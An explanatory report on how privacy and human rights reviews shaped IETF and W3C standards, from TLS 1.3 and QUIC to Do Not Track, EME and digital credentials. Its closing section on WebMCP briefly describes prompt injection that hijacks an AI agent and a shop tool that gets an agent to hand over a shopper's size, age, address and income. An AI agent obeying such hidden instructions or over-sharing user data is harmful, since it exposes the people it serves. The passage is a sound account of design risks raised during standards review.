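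Their most contentious recommendation concerned the spin bit, a single bit in a packet's header that flips once per round trip between the two ends of a connection. Anyone along the path can time the flips to measure the delay. Supporters argued that operators need such measurements to run their networks and that a signal designed for the purpose was the safest way to provide them. Opponents replied that nobody knew what else people might do with the bit. Martini and ten Oever sided with the opponents and suggested leaving it out. They also recommended requiring, rather than just advising, that error messages use UTF-8, an encoding that covers most of the world's scripts, and labeling each message with its language.

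The questionnaire's categories did not fit the reviewers' findings especially well. The reviewers reported no implications for decentralisation, yet one of the review's most important concerns was that QUIC might concentrate more kinds of traffic with large companies, partly because those companies could run it most easily. They discussed this at length under "outcome transparency", so anyone who checked only the decentralisation heading would have missed it.

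QUIC's final specification, RFC 9000 (2021), makes the spin bit optional for either end of a connection. An end that uses it must still disable it for a random selection of connections or network paths, so that turning it off does not look unusual. The specification still only recommends UTF-8 for error messages, though it states that they carry no language labels.

The documents don't establish that the review helped make the spin bit optional. The working group had been arguing about the bit since June 2017, and some of the engineers Martini and ten Oever interviewed already shared their concerns. The review appeared only 12 days before the group was due to discuss whether to include the bit. The final text could have been the same without the review. Messages in which engineers cited the review as a reason for changing their minds would be much better evidence, as would interviews with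 the people who settled the wording. Comparing drafts can also miss influence, because an author who expects awkward questions may drop a bad idea before writing it down.

### How much reviewing happens now

Nobody had proposed a standard human rights section for RFCs when RFC 8280 came out, so researchers have no series of such sections to count the way Doty counted mentions of security. RFC 8492 has one, but it is satirical. The reviews have no formal status. The QUIC review, by Martini and ten Oever, was an individual contribution that expired in April 2019 without entering any RFC stream, according to the IETF's record.

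RFC 9620 thanks five people for conducting human rights reviews but does not say how many reviews were done. It also describes privacy reviews and human rights assessments as "neither standardized nor implemented" at the IETF. That is slightly too strong, since people had done some reviews, but it is striking that HRPC published it seven years after its first guidelines. The description is also consistent with ITU's wider study, which found limited evidence that standards bodies were using the available human rights guidance.

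HRPC remains active and has met more than 30 times. Its recent agendas consist mostly of talks. The IETF (2025) agenda for the November session in Montreal lists two talks on Chinese internet controls, followed by a discussion of drafts. The IETF (2026) agenda for the following March, in Shenzhen, lists talks on child safety, online harm, and whether security conflicts with interoperability. The IETF (2026) agenda for July, in Vienna, lists talks on internet measurement and cloud computing and a discussion of new ways to bring human rights law into standards work. The three sessions total four and a half hours, and none of the agendas names a working group's draft for review.

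In July 2026, HRPC was also working on two documents of its own, one about freedom of association and the other about technology in intimate partner violence. These could help future reviewers recognise harms that a general questionnaire misses. Individual reviews may be continuing without appearing on meeting agendas, since any participant can write one and send it directly to a working group. Martini and ten Oever belonged to a review team that had its own mailing list and did much of its work between meetings.

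## What changed in internet protocols

Drafts, RFCs and mailing lists record how IETF protocols changed, often in great detail. It is much harder to tell whether a review caused a particular change, because engineers usually had other reasons to make it. Three questions help:

1. Did anyone propose the change before the review? If so, the review may have helped the proposal to pass but did not prompt it.
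2. Who sponsored the change? If engineers were already pushing for it, they might have succeeded without a reviewer.
3. Did commercial interests point the same way? Companies that stood to gain from a change might have made it anyway.

The answers can weaken a claim that a review mattered, but they can't prove one.

### The refusal to build in wiretaps

In 1999 telephone calls were starting to move onto the internet. Telephone companies had long helped the police with wiretaps, often because the law required it, and equipment makers built wiretapping features into their products. Some members of an IETF working group on telephone switches asked whether their new protocol should have such features. The IESG put the question to the whole IETF in an email, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (1999), and asked, among other things, whether another standards body would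 do the work if the IETF refused.

Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on wiretapping, and 29 spoke at a plenary meeting in Washington. Many spoke against adding wiretapping features to protocols and very few spoke strongly for it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands. The IETF (2000) then decided in RFC 2804 not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards, for mostly technical reasons. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, while IETF protocols have to work in all of them. A wiretapping feature also makes a protocol more complex, which tends to create security flaws, and criminals may be able to use the feature too.

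The policy takes no position on whether wiretapping is wrong. IETF participants disagreed about that, and a protocol has "no means of detecting the morality of an act". Brian Carpenter, who later described human rights as a societal problem, chaired the IAB when it endorsed the policy.

This case is some of the better evidence that review can influence standards, even though the review was a one-off debate with no questionnaire. Some manufacturers already built features similar to the proposed one, but the IETF left it out after the debate. Few people defended the feature, so the working group might have rejected it anyway.

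The refusal didn't keep wiretapping out of networks. Some telephone standards bodies had already added interception features to their standards, and Cisco, which makes network equipment, later published its interception design as RFC 3924. The IESG attached a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs are vendor-specific and not a topic for IETF standards. Publishing the design was consistent with the policy, which favoured making wiretapping designs public so that outsiders could look for flaws.

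### Mass surveillance as an attack

The IETF went further after June 2013, when Snowden's documents on the US National Security Agency (NSA) began to appear. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) contains four personal accounts of what followed. Stephen Farrell, then on the IESG, recalls informal meetings in July 2013, a new mailing list in August, a crowded plenary in November and a workshop for 150 engineers early the next year. The Last Call for a document of only a few pages then drew more than 1,000 emails.

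*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258, Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) uses "attack" to mean behaviour that subverts what the people communicating intend, without their agreement. The attacker's motive is irrelevant because a spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same technique, and a protocol open to one of them is open to the others. The IETF therefore did not have to decide whether the NSA's programmes were justified.

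RFC 7258 (Farrell and Tschofenig) represents the consensus of the IETF, unlike HRPC's guidelines. It also demands more of specification authors, who need a good answer if asked whether mass surveillance is relevant to their work and how they have considered it. They don't have to add a new section about it. The RFC also accepts that operators need some monitoring to run their networks and filter spam, and it rules out making networks unmanageable.

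This commitment came from the leaks, not from a values review. The privacy guidance in RFC 6973 was almost finished by then, but work on it had produced no comparable response. According to Farrell, many working groups have since cited RFC 7258 to justify privacy work. He co-wrote it, so he has some reason to rate it highly, and groups may cite it only to support decisions they have already made.

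Farrell is more critical of what engineers did about advertising. He thinks many of the industry's data collection schemes fit the definition of an attack in RFC 7258, but the technical community has not treated them that way. He attributes this partly to a technical limit: a protocol can't stop a company from sharing data it already holds. He also thinks engineers were less annoyed about surveillance when their own employers were doing it. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that restating a value in technical terms isn't enough when powerful companies would lose from it.

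### Why TLS 1.3 dropped static RSA

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, among others. Before a browser and a server can encrypt anything, they need a shared secret. In older versions of TLS they could use a method called static RSA:

1. The server has a long-term pair of keys and publishes one of them.
2. The browser invents a secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
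3. The server decrypts the secret with its private key, and both sides use it to derive the keys for the connection.

The private key may stay the same for years, so someone who records encrypted traffic today and steals the key in three years can read all of that traffic.

TLS 1.3 instead uses the Diffie-Hellman method. In an example with small numbers, the browser and server publicly agree on 5 and 23. The browser secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The server secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. The browser then divides 19⁶ by 23, and the server divides 8¹⁵ by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19. With numbers of a realistic size, working out the secret from these is impractical for an ordinary computer.

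With forward secrecy, both sides generate new keys for every connection and then delete them, so someone who later breaks into the server finds nothing that can decrypt recordings of earlier connections.

The TLS working group discussed whether to remove static RSA in London on 4 March 2014. The minutes record a large hum for removing it and none for keeping it (IETF, 2014). Eric Rescorla, one of the group's chairs, said the aim was partly to simplify the protocol. His co-chair Salowey (2014), in *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3*, gave the mailing list several reasons: static RSA lacked forward secrecy, only the browser contributed to the secret, RSA was weakening with age, and the protocol would be easier to analyse without it. He confirmed the consensus on 26 April.

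RFC 7258 came out the following month, and HRPC did not yet exist, so neither can have prompted the change. Snowden's disclosures may have helped. Salowey told the security news site Threatpost, in *TLS 1.3 Working Group Has Consensus to Deprecate RSA Key Transport*, that concern about security had grown over the past year. But Farrell says work on TLS 1.3 began mainly because researchers had found a series of attacks on earlier versions. He credits Snowden more directly for another feature, encrypting more of the messages that set up a connection.

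The London meeting also considered a privacy measure that would have made TLS more complicated. A browser normally sends the name of the website it is requesting without encryption, so that a server hosting many sites can present the right one. Hiding the name could have required extra messages and more stored keys. The hum for hiding it was only slightly louder than the hum against, and engineers were still working on the problem in 2023. Both measures protected privacy from the same kind of eavesdropper, but removing static RSA also made the protocol simpler, which is probably why it was so much easier to agree on.

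### The banks' objection

Static RSA was useful to companies that monitored their own networks. A bank could give a monitoring device a copy of its server's private key, and the device could then decrypt traffic as it passed. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the working group on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry association. BITS represented about 100 of the country's 150 largest financial companies. Kennedy explained that these companies decrypted traffic to detect fraud and malware, trace faults, and keep legally required records of brokers' communications. He argued that the alternatives were slow, costly or easy for a dishonest employee to evade, and asked the group to delay its Last Call until it had found a workable solution.

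Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, refused the banks' request and replied that it had come too late. TLS 1.3 was on its fifteenth draft, and static RSA had been removed about a dozen drafts earlier. Dave Garrett, another participant, noted in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that many services, including Facebook, already preferred forward secrecy. Large web companies therefore had little to lose from the change. CircleID's *Humming an Open Internet Demise in London* (2018), an opinion piece hostile to TLS 1.3, goes further and lists the interests of online content companies as a secondary cause of the protocol, after Snowden's disclosures.

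In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, Kennedy described the dispute as a conflict between two security requirements. That seems fair, since a bank that can't inspect its traffic may miss an intruder. In reply to a similar complaint, Rich Salz said that nothing had ever stopped network operators from joining the mailing list. But some of the richest companies in the United States were two and a half years late to the decision, so a small charity trying to follow the same list may well miss decisions too.

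In 2017 supporters of monitoring proposed a workaround. Green's *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman* accepted that the new method was better in nearly all ways but suggested that servers inside a data centre could reuse their secret number. In the example above, the server would keep 15 and share it with a monitoring device. When the browser sent 8, the device would calculate 8¹⁵ and get the same secret as the server. The protocol would not have to change, but the server would lose some forward secrecy until it next replaced its number.

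Fenter, Green and colleagues presented the idea to the working group that July in *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (2017). They said that companies might otherwise avoid TLS 1.3 or invent something worse. They also argued that the idea did not breach the wiretapping policy of 2000, RFC 2804, which counts interception as wiretapping only if none of the recipients knows about it. Here the server would know. They were right about the wording, but on that reading the policy offers little protection to a customer whose bank shares the key without telling anyone outside the bank. Russ Housley, one of the presenters, reported that the room was evenly split on whether to work on data-centre monitoring at all.

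The next version, IETF's *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, required both the client (such as a browser) and the server to opt in. Farrell objected in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018) to spending more meeting time on the subject. The chairs replied in the same thread that the group had not agreed to stop discussing it either. At the March 2018 meeting, according to the IETF (2018) minutes, Ted Lemon warned that governments might force operators to hand over keys. Others pointed out that a client would not know who received its key, and that nobody had formally analysed the design. Participants hummed to show their support or opposition, and there was no consensus to adopt the draft.

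The order of events helped the opponents of monitoring. Static RSA had already been removed, so the banks needed a consensus to bring back something like it, and they failed because participants were divided. If the banks had come in large numbers in March 2014, the same division could have kept static RSA in the protocol.

### The rival version from ETSI

BITS had also taken its idea to ETSI in 2017, according to PortSwigger's *No going back on forward secrecy*. In October 2018, about two months after the IETF published TLS 1.3, ETSI released eTLS, a variant for company networks and data centres (*CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3*, 2018). eTLS differs from TLS 1.3 in two ways: the server uses a fixed key pair, and its certificate includes a notice that eTLS is in use (Belyavsky, *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, 2018, quoting the specification).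 ETSI (2018) advertised it as "created by industry, for industry".

The IETF's main complaint, made in its *Liaison statement*, was that the name eTLS would make people think the protocol was a version of TLS. ETSI agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, suggested "Extra Terrible Security". It also reported that supporters had asked the US standards agency NIST to recommend eTLS in its guidelines. A public database of security flaws now lists ETS because it lacks forward secrecy for each session; INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) reproduces the entry. ETSI nonetheless published a new edition, *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019), under the new name.

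The IETF twice declined to support monitoring, first after the IESG raised the question in 1999 and later for TLS. Each time, the people who wanted it went to another organisation or published their own design. The TLS refusal still mattered, because a company that wants the weaker version must now choose it deliberately instead of getting it as an ordinary option in the standard.

### The spin bit

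The dispute over QUIC's spin bit was also about what operators may see. QUIC encrypts much of the information that operators had used to measure delay, and the spin bit restores a little of it. The server copies the bit from the latest packet it has received, while the client sends the opposite of the last one it received. If the client starts with 0, the server returns 0 and the client then sends 1, so the bit flips once per round trip. Flips 40 milliseconds apart therefore mean a round trip of about 40 milliseconds.

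Under the compromise in RFC 9000, an endpoint that uses the optional bit must disable it on at least one in 16 network paths or connections, chosen at random. Each endpoint chooses independently, so the signal is missing from at least about 12% of connections even when both endpoints support it. Operators can still estimate typical delays from the remaining connections.

Cath describes the choice over QUIC's spin bit as one between users' privacy and the industry's need to monitor networks, and both sides got part of what they wanted. The working group was already arguing about the bit when Martini and ten Oever reviewed it, and the group did not follow their advice to leave it out. Companies' interests differed, because operators wanted the measurements while the companies running QUIC needed them less.

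### Encrypted DNS and the power of resolvers

Query name minimisation reduced the information sent to DNS servers, but anyone on the path between a phone and its resolver could still read the phone's lookups. The IETF published two ways to encrypt them. DNS over TLS (2016) uses a dedicated port, so a network operator can tell that someone is making encrypted lookups and block them. DNS over HTTPS (2018) sends lookups in the same form as ordinary web traffic, which makes them much harder to single out.

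Farrell traces both protocols to Edward Snowden's disclosures. Farzaneh Badiei (also spelled Badii), the critic of "Values in Design", agrees in the same collection that the disclosures helped. She writes that engineers would previously have seen private lookups as expensive or unnecessary. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names, wrote the specification for DNS over HTTPS. Browser makers had little to lose from it, but internet providers stood to lose information about their customers and an easy way to block sites.

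Encrypting DNS lookups can also change who is able to log them. Suppose 100 internet providers each run a resolver for a million customers and can log those customers' lookups. If a browser used by half of all these customers starts sending their lookups to one outside company, that company can log the lookups of 50 million people and the providers no longer can. This may make people much safer if their government controls the local provider, but it may leave those with a trustworthy provider worse off, particularly if the outside company is in a country with weaker privacy law. Opponents of DNS over HTTPS also worry that it will bypass filters that protect children and deny police access to data.

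In RFC 8280, HRPC warned about concentration a year before the IETF published DNS over HTTPS. The warning concerned users who switch resolvers themselves, not browser makers who switch them for everyone, but the risk was much the same. This counts against Badiei and Fidler's view that people can assess a protocol's politics only after its design is finished. But the warning didn't settle the matter, because the DNS over HTTPS specification leaves the choice of resolver to others. Farrell calls the shift in control controversial but thinks the IETF "did its job" by defining the protocols. When a specification leaves such a decision to companies, a reviewer who objects to what they will probably do has nothing in the text to correct.

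### Randomised device addresses

Every Wi-Fi device has a hardware (MAC) address that nearby equipment can see and that manufacturers traditionally set once. Version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6) exposed this address more widely because devices commonly used it to build their internet addresses. A laptop with the hardware address 00:1a:2b:3c:4d:5e would produce 021a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e as the second half of its internet address. Only the first half changed when the owner went from home to an office or a café, so any website the laptop visited could recognise it in all three places.

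In 2001, 12 years before Snowden's leaks and its own privacy guidance, the IETF published a fix that has devices use temporary random numbers instead. The leaked documents later described tracking by hardware address. According to Farrell, device makers and the IEEE, which sets Wi-Fi standards, then began work on randomising the hardware addresses themselves. The IETF set up a group called MADINAS to deal with the side effects. For instance, a hotel network that recognises paying guests by their hardware addresses might ask them to pay again each time those addresses change.

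Here the engineers acted on privacy long before anyone asked them to fill out a questionnaire about it. The manufacturers who had to make the change could present it to customers as an improvement, and it most hurt those who used the addresses to identify devices. Privacy review may have kept engineers thinking about privacy, but it is hard to find anything in this history that depended on it.

### Detecting unwanted Bluetooth trackers

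A Bluetooth tracker is a small tag that people attach to keys or luggage. Passing phones detect its signal, and the owner can see on a map where they detected it. A stalker can hide a tag in someone else's bag and track that person the same way. Tags regularly change their random identifiers, since strangers could use a fixed identifier to follow the owner. But this makes stalking harder to prevent, because a victim's phone may see ten different identifiers in a day and fail to notice that they all came from the same tag.

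Apple and Google proposed a common method of detecting unwanted trackers in May 2023 and brought it to the IETF. ITU cites this work as an example of a wider change, in which new working groups start by defining a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. The threat model for unwanted trackers has to cover an abusive partner who, unlike a distant spy agency, may know the victim's routines and have access to their phone.

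This work is the closest to what supporters of early review have asked for, but it is poor evidence that a review can change a design. It was started to prevent abuse, so a reviewer had no earlier plan to alter. Apple and Google also had good commercial reasons to stop people from associating trackers with stalking.

### Comparing the cases

| Change | Value served | Main sponsor | Opponents or critics | Evidence that review mattered |
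|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wiretapping features in IETF standards (2000) | Privacy, security | IETF leaders, after open debate | A few participants who wanted the features | Fairly strong, but the feature had little support |
| Mass surveillance treated as an attack (2014) | Privacy | IETF security specialists | Participants who disliked making it formal policy | Weak; the leaks prompted it |
| Static RSA removed from TLS 1.3 (agreed 2014) | Privacy, security | TLS working group | Banks and data-centre operators, from 2016 | Very weak; security and simplicity explain it |
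| No monitoring option in TLS 1.3 (2017–18) | Privacy, security | Opponents of monitoring in the working group | Banks and data-centre operators | Moderate; both sides argued about surveillance, but without a formal review |
| Spin bit optional and randomly disabled (2021) | Privacy | QUIC working group | People on both sides who wanted more | Weak; the argument predated the review |
| Encrypted DNS (2016–18) | Privacy, access to information | DNS and browser engineers | Some network operators and child-safety advocates | Weak; a warning about concentration had no clear effect |
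| Randomised device addresses (from 2001) | Privacy | Engineers and device makers | Operators who identify devices by address | Very weak; the work began long before |
| Detection of unwanted trackers (from 2023) | Physical safety, privacy | Apple and Google | None prominent | Unclear; safety was the purpose from the start |

Formal human rights review had less influence than broader debates. HRPC reviewed QUIC and discussed DNS, but its input did not clearly decide the outcome in either case. The broader debates were especially influential when the IETF's leaders organised them and they resulted in a policy that later working groups had to take into account.

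Laws can also solve problems that engineers have struggled to fix. Badiei's example is the public records of domain name owners, which exposed people's personal details. Engineers tried for years to replace the old lookup system, and one attempt proved too difficult to implement. They eventually produced a protocol that could hide sensitive details from some users, but she writes that it took the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to make ICANN address the problem.

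A list of well-known changes is a biased sample, however. Suppose reviewers examined 40 drafts, and 10 were later changed to protect privacy better. A history of those 10 would show a review before every improvement. But if 100 of 400 unreviewed drafts improved in the same way, the rate would be 25% in both groups, and the reviews would have made no difference. Reviewers may also choose drafts whose authors already care about privacy, which would make the reviews look more effective than they are.

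The bias can also run the other way. Historians write about disputes in which large companies have a lot at stake, which a volunteer's review is least likely to decide. A reviewer who persuades two authors to delete an unnecessary identifier may do some good without anyone writing about it. Failed proposals are also easy to miss. Farrell mentions an attempt to encrypt MPLS, a technique operators use to direct traffic through their networks. The attempt lapsed because few people were interested and another method was already in use. A better study would pick drafts at random before looking at what happened to them, then compare the reviewed ones with similar drafts that nobody reviewed. The IETF's archives are open enough to allow this.

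## Web standards whose reviewers could delay a specification

An IETF working group can ignore a human rights review and still publish its protocol. At W3C, a specification can't reach the later stages until its working group shows that people outside the group had a reasonable chance to review it. The group must ask W3C's privacy specialists, among others, to review it. If they think the group has dismissed a problem, they can object formally and take the dispute to W3C's Council.

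W3C has required this proof only since 2019. Doty's counts of documents that mention privacy were published in 2015, before the requirement. Three of W3C's best-known disputes over users' rights also began before it, although members could already object formally.

### How a specification gets through review

W3C's *Document Review* describes the usual route:

1. The authors answer a questionnaire about security and privacy. One question is whether a feature exposes only the information it needs to work.
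2. They write a privacy section and ask the Privacy Working Group to review it. W3C tells them to consider their questionnaire answers, RFC 6973 and a guide to preventing fingerprinting, which means recognising a device by its characteristics instead of by a cookie.
3. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a panel that advises on how the parts of the web fit together, reviews the design. Other groups check security, accessibility and support for the world's languages.
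4. Reviewers attach a "needs-resolution" label to problems that they expect the authors to solve. The authors can close their own discussion of a problem but may not remove the label.
5. The working group asks to advance to Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites companies to try the specification out. If the reviewers still disagree, W3C's staff assess the dispute, and the reviewers can file a formal objection.

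The questionnaire dates from about 2015. In *privacy/security guidance docs for W3C groups*, Zhu (2015) asked privacy engineers that March to comment on an early version. Zhu explained that new specifications had often introduced ways to track people, by accident or on purpose, and hoped that "encouraging/forcing" groups to review their own work would help. The TAG and the privacy group have kept revising the document, and W3C's *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2025) is the April 2025 version.

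A working group may go ahead if its reviewers never reply, which leaves a large gap in the rule. Authors must request a review and deal with any comments they receive, but they don't need anyone's approval. W3C warns them that a review group may need more than two weeks just to find an available reviewer.

A formal objection has more force. W3C staff have up to 90 days to find a compromise. If they fail, they write a report for the Council, which either overrules the objection or upholds it and cancels the original decision. The Council can suggest a better design but cannot impose one. Objectors also have to make their own case, and someone who argues only that a feature is "bad for privacy" should not expect the Council to research the claim. This keeps the Council's workload down but favours objectors with the resources to gather evidence.

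W3C lists ten completed cases under the formal Council process. The Council overruled objections in five of them and upheld one, which concerned a plan to declare obsolete an old interface for making phones vibrate. In three cases Council members unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation, and the Council handed the remaining case, about a working group on advertising technology, to the chief executive. Objectors probably do better than this suggests, since disputes that the staff settle early never reach the list. W3C wants to settle more disputes early, and its current process document, in force since 18 August 2025, adds a formal stage for resolving disagreements about a new group's charter before W3C's members review it.

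### What the Battery Status review missed

The Battery Status API let a web page find out how full a device's battery was and how many seconds it would take to charge or run down. A page could use this to save power. When the specification became a Candidate Recommendation in 2012, it stated that the information had "minimal impact on privacy or fingerprinting", so browsers did not have to ask for permission before sharing it.

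*The Leaking Battery* (2015), by Olejnik, Acar, Castelluccia and Diaz, showed that battery readings could be used to track a device across websites. For example, an advertising company's script might run on both a news site and an online shop. If it read a battery level of 43% with 8,940 seconds left on the news site, and the same two numbers in the shop a few seconds later, the two visits very likely came from the same device, because the researchers calculated that about 14 million combinations were possible. Deleting cookies between the visits would not prevent the match. The readings changed about every 30 seconds, so the method only worked over short periods.

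Firefox on Linux had a longer-lasting problem because it reported the battery level to many decimal places. The level is the remaining charge divided by the battery's full capacity. A reading of 0.428571 is almost exactly 3/7, which suggests the capacity is a multiple of seven units, and the real readings had enough digits to narrow it down much further. A battery's capacity changes slowly, so it can help identify a device for days. Rounding the reading to 0.43 hides this information, and Firefox soon reduced the precision.

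In 2016 Englehardt and Narayanan examined a million websites and found two tracking scripts that read a device's battery status. Mozilla removed web pages' access to this information in Firefox 52 in March 2017, and the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, deleted their unreleased version of the feature. Chrome kept the feature and later restricted it to HTTPS pages.

The specification already included a statement about privacy, as a compulsory privacy section would have required, but the statement was wrong and nobody with the skill to test it had done so in time. Participants told Doty much the same about security sections, which improved once specialists began to scrutinise them. W3C seems to have learned from the case, since it lists Olejnik among the questionnaire's former editors. But outside researchers found the flaw and browser makers fixed it, three to five years after a reviewer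 could have had it changed with an edit to the draft.

### Do Not Track and duties that fall on websites

Do Not Track was a setting that made a browser add the line "DNT: 1" to its requests, telling each website that the user did not want to be tracked. It did not block tracking, so it worked only if the website complied. W3C set up a working group in September 2011 to agree on the signal and on what websites should do when they received it.

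The group included advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and academics, and they could not agree on what tracking was. A newspaper collects data about a reader when it records which of its own articles they open, and so does an advertising company when it combines the reader's visits to the newspaper, a pharmacy and a shoe shop. The specification eventually defined tracking as the second kind of behaviour, in which someone links a person's activity across different contexts. The group still disagreed about exceptions, such as collecting data to detect fraud or to count how many people had seen an advertisement.

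In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default did not express anyone's choice and that they need not honour it. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, left the W3C talks in September 2013. W3C published a Candidate Recommendation in 2015 but closed the working group in January 2019, citing too little deployment and no sign that it would grow. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, partly because an unusual setting could itself help to identify a browser.

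Doty saw the dispute from inside as W3C's staff contact for the group. In a 2013 article, he and Deirdre Mulligan called specifications of this kind "techno-policy standards" because their writers have to settle a policy question as well as a technical one. In 2010, the two had reported with Erik Wilde on a similar weakness in W3C's interface for sharing a user's location. Websites seldom gave users the explanations that its specification called for.

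A privacy review would not have made Do Not Track succeed, since its working group had already spent over seven years working almost entirely on privacy. The protection depended on companies that would lose money by complying. By contrast, a browser maker can protect its users by rounding a battery reading, without any website's cooperation.

### The vote on Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a web page play a film through copy-protection software in the browser. Employees of Netflix, Google and Microsoft wrote the specification. Before EME, film services usually relied on plug-ins, which had broad access to a user's computer. The final specification requires that any identifier that distinguishes a user's device be different for each website and that browsers let users delete it.

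EFF, which had joined W3C to fight EME, objected mainly to the US copyright law surrounding it, which forbids people to break copy protection even for many otherwise lawful purposes. A researcher who looked for security flaws in the software, or a volunteer who adapted a film for colour-blind viewers, could therefore be sued. EFF proposed that W3C's members promise not to bring such lawsuits unless the person had also broken another law.

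Members did not agree on a promise. Tim Berners-Lee, who still decided objections at the time, overruled those from EFF and others on 6 July 2017. He argued that film companies would use copy protection anyway, and that users were safer watching in a browser than in the companies' own apps. EFF gathered enough support to force W3C's first vote on an appeal. Of the 185 members who took part, 108 (58%) supported publishing EME, 57 (31%) opposed it and 20 (11%) abstained. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

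EFF got much further than HRPC's reviewers could have with an IETF draft, because it obtained a formal decision with reasons, an appeal and a count of those who disagreed. It still lost on the point it cared about most. It wanted companies to give up a legal right, which no change to the text of EME could have achieved. The major browsers were already shipping EME before the vote, so a different result would have withheld W3C's approval from a technology already in use.

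### An overruled objection to digital identity

The Digital Credentials API lets a website ask for an official document, such as a driving licence, that a user keeps in a wallet app. When W3C proposed adding the API to a working group's charter, it received a formal objection that the API could harm society. For example, if showing a licence takes one tap, websites that never needed a visitor's legal name may start to demand it.

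The Council overruled the objection in February 2025 but recommended that the working group address the concerns. The TAG goes further in W3C's *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials*, agreeing that government-issued credentials have "great potential" to cause the harms the objectors listed. W3C staff were still drawing attention to the objection a year later, in Onofri (2026), *Security and Privacy challenges of the Digital Credentials API*.

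Browser makers shipped the interface before the group finished. Corbado, a company that sells login technology, reports that Chrome and Safari released it in September 2025, while Mozilla still formally opposed it.

A second objection concerned an ISO standard that the specification requires readers to consult but that they have to pay to read. *Team report on the Formal Objection* (Lafon, 2026) reproduces the objection, which described the W3C work as one of the few ways to press for free access. The objector did not want to give that up in the hope that ISO would act by itself. The Council overruled this objection too, in a report published in June (W3C, 2026). A volunteer who wants to examine how an identity check treats personal data may now have to pay for some of the information needed.

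### What W3C's principles add

W3C has also written down what reviewers should protect. In December 2024 its members endorsed the Ethical Web Principles as the first W3C Statement, a document with the organisation's formal approval. *Privacy Principles*, edited by Berjon and Yasskin (2025), became a Statement on 15 May 2025. Both faced formal objections. According to Lafon (2024), one side in the privacy dispute held that advertising and the use of personal data were the only way to pay for online content, while the drafters thought other ways were possible.

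The argument resembles the one over Do Not Track. This time the privacy advocates won, but the stakes were much lower, because a company can accept a general principle without changing any product. Reviewers may find the Statements useful later, since they can cite a position W3C has adopted instead of offering their own opinion.

AI has its own ethics document, *Ethical Principles for Web Machine Learning*, which the Web Machine Learning Working Group first published in 2022. It adapts UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which covers matters such as privacy, fairness and human oversight, for people who design browser features. It is a group note without the standing of a W3C Statement, and nobody has to follow it.

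### The review of WebMCP

WebMCP lets a web page offer an AI agent a list of tools. On an airline's site, an agent could call a flight-search tool with two airports and a date, instead of working out which boxes to fill in. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but WebMCP is a browser interface and does not use the protocol. Google and Microsoft engineers are designing it in a community group that anyone may join. The group's work is not yet on the path to becoming a standard.

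The designers knew about some of the dangers early. A Microsoft presentation from November 2025, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions that hijack an agent, and tools that ask for more personal data than they need. For example, a dishonest clothes shop could offer a search tool that asks for the shopper's size, age, address and income, and an agent that knew these details might supply them all. In another case, a shopper only wants to see the final cart, but the agent misunderstands an ambiguous tool. The presentation leaves open whether the site or the agent would be to blame.

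In February 2026, Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list that the draft's section on security and privacy contained only a link to a separate document. Chrome already included an early version that developers could switch on.

Anssi Kostiainen, the group's chair, told members in May that W3C did not require community groups to seek wide review. The group decided to seek it anyway, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) of 14 May. It was also preparing to move WebMCP to a working group, and Kostiainen said at a June meeting that the group was expected to ask for reviews to inform that move (W3C, 2026). The group seems to have sought voluntary review sooner because it expected a required one later.

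The group requested a privacy review of WebMCP on 25 June, with a target date of 1 August. On 20 August, Kostiainen reported in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) that the privacy reviewers had discussed WebMCP but had not yet given an official response. W3C's security specialists had held two sessions on it and drafted a threat model.

The TAG's discussions were much more heated. W3C's *Incubation* (2026), the record of the review, quotes a member who predicted in June that "This will be exploited." Others worried that companies would adopt something less safe if the TAG simply refused. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, replied that most of the security concerns applied to AI agents in general. An agent can already type someone's social security number into the wrong web form, and no browser interface can prevent that. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, agreed but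 argued that W3C should improve on current practice before building agents into the web.

They also disagreed about the basic design. In June the WebKit team announced its opposition to WebMCP. Grigsby's (2026) *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* reports that the team wanted sites to describe their functions better in ordinary web code, which would also help people who use screen readers. In a statement quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team cited the specification's own caveat that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". Farolino answered with figures from a Chrome trial on live websites, where developers had registered tools about 172 million times by writing code and only about 20,000 times through the simpler method based on web forms. The figures show that developers prefer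 writing code, but they don't measure which method is safer for users.

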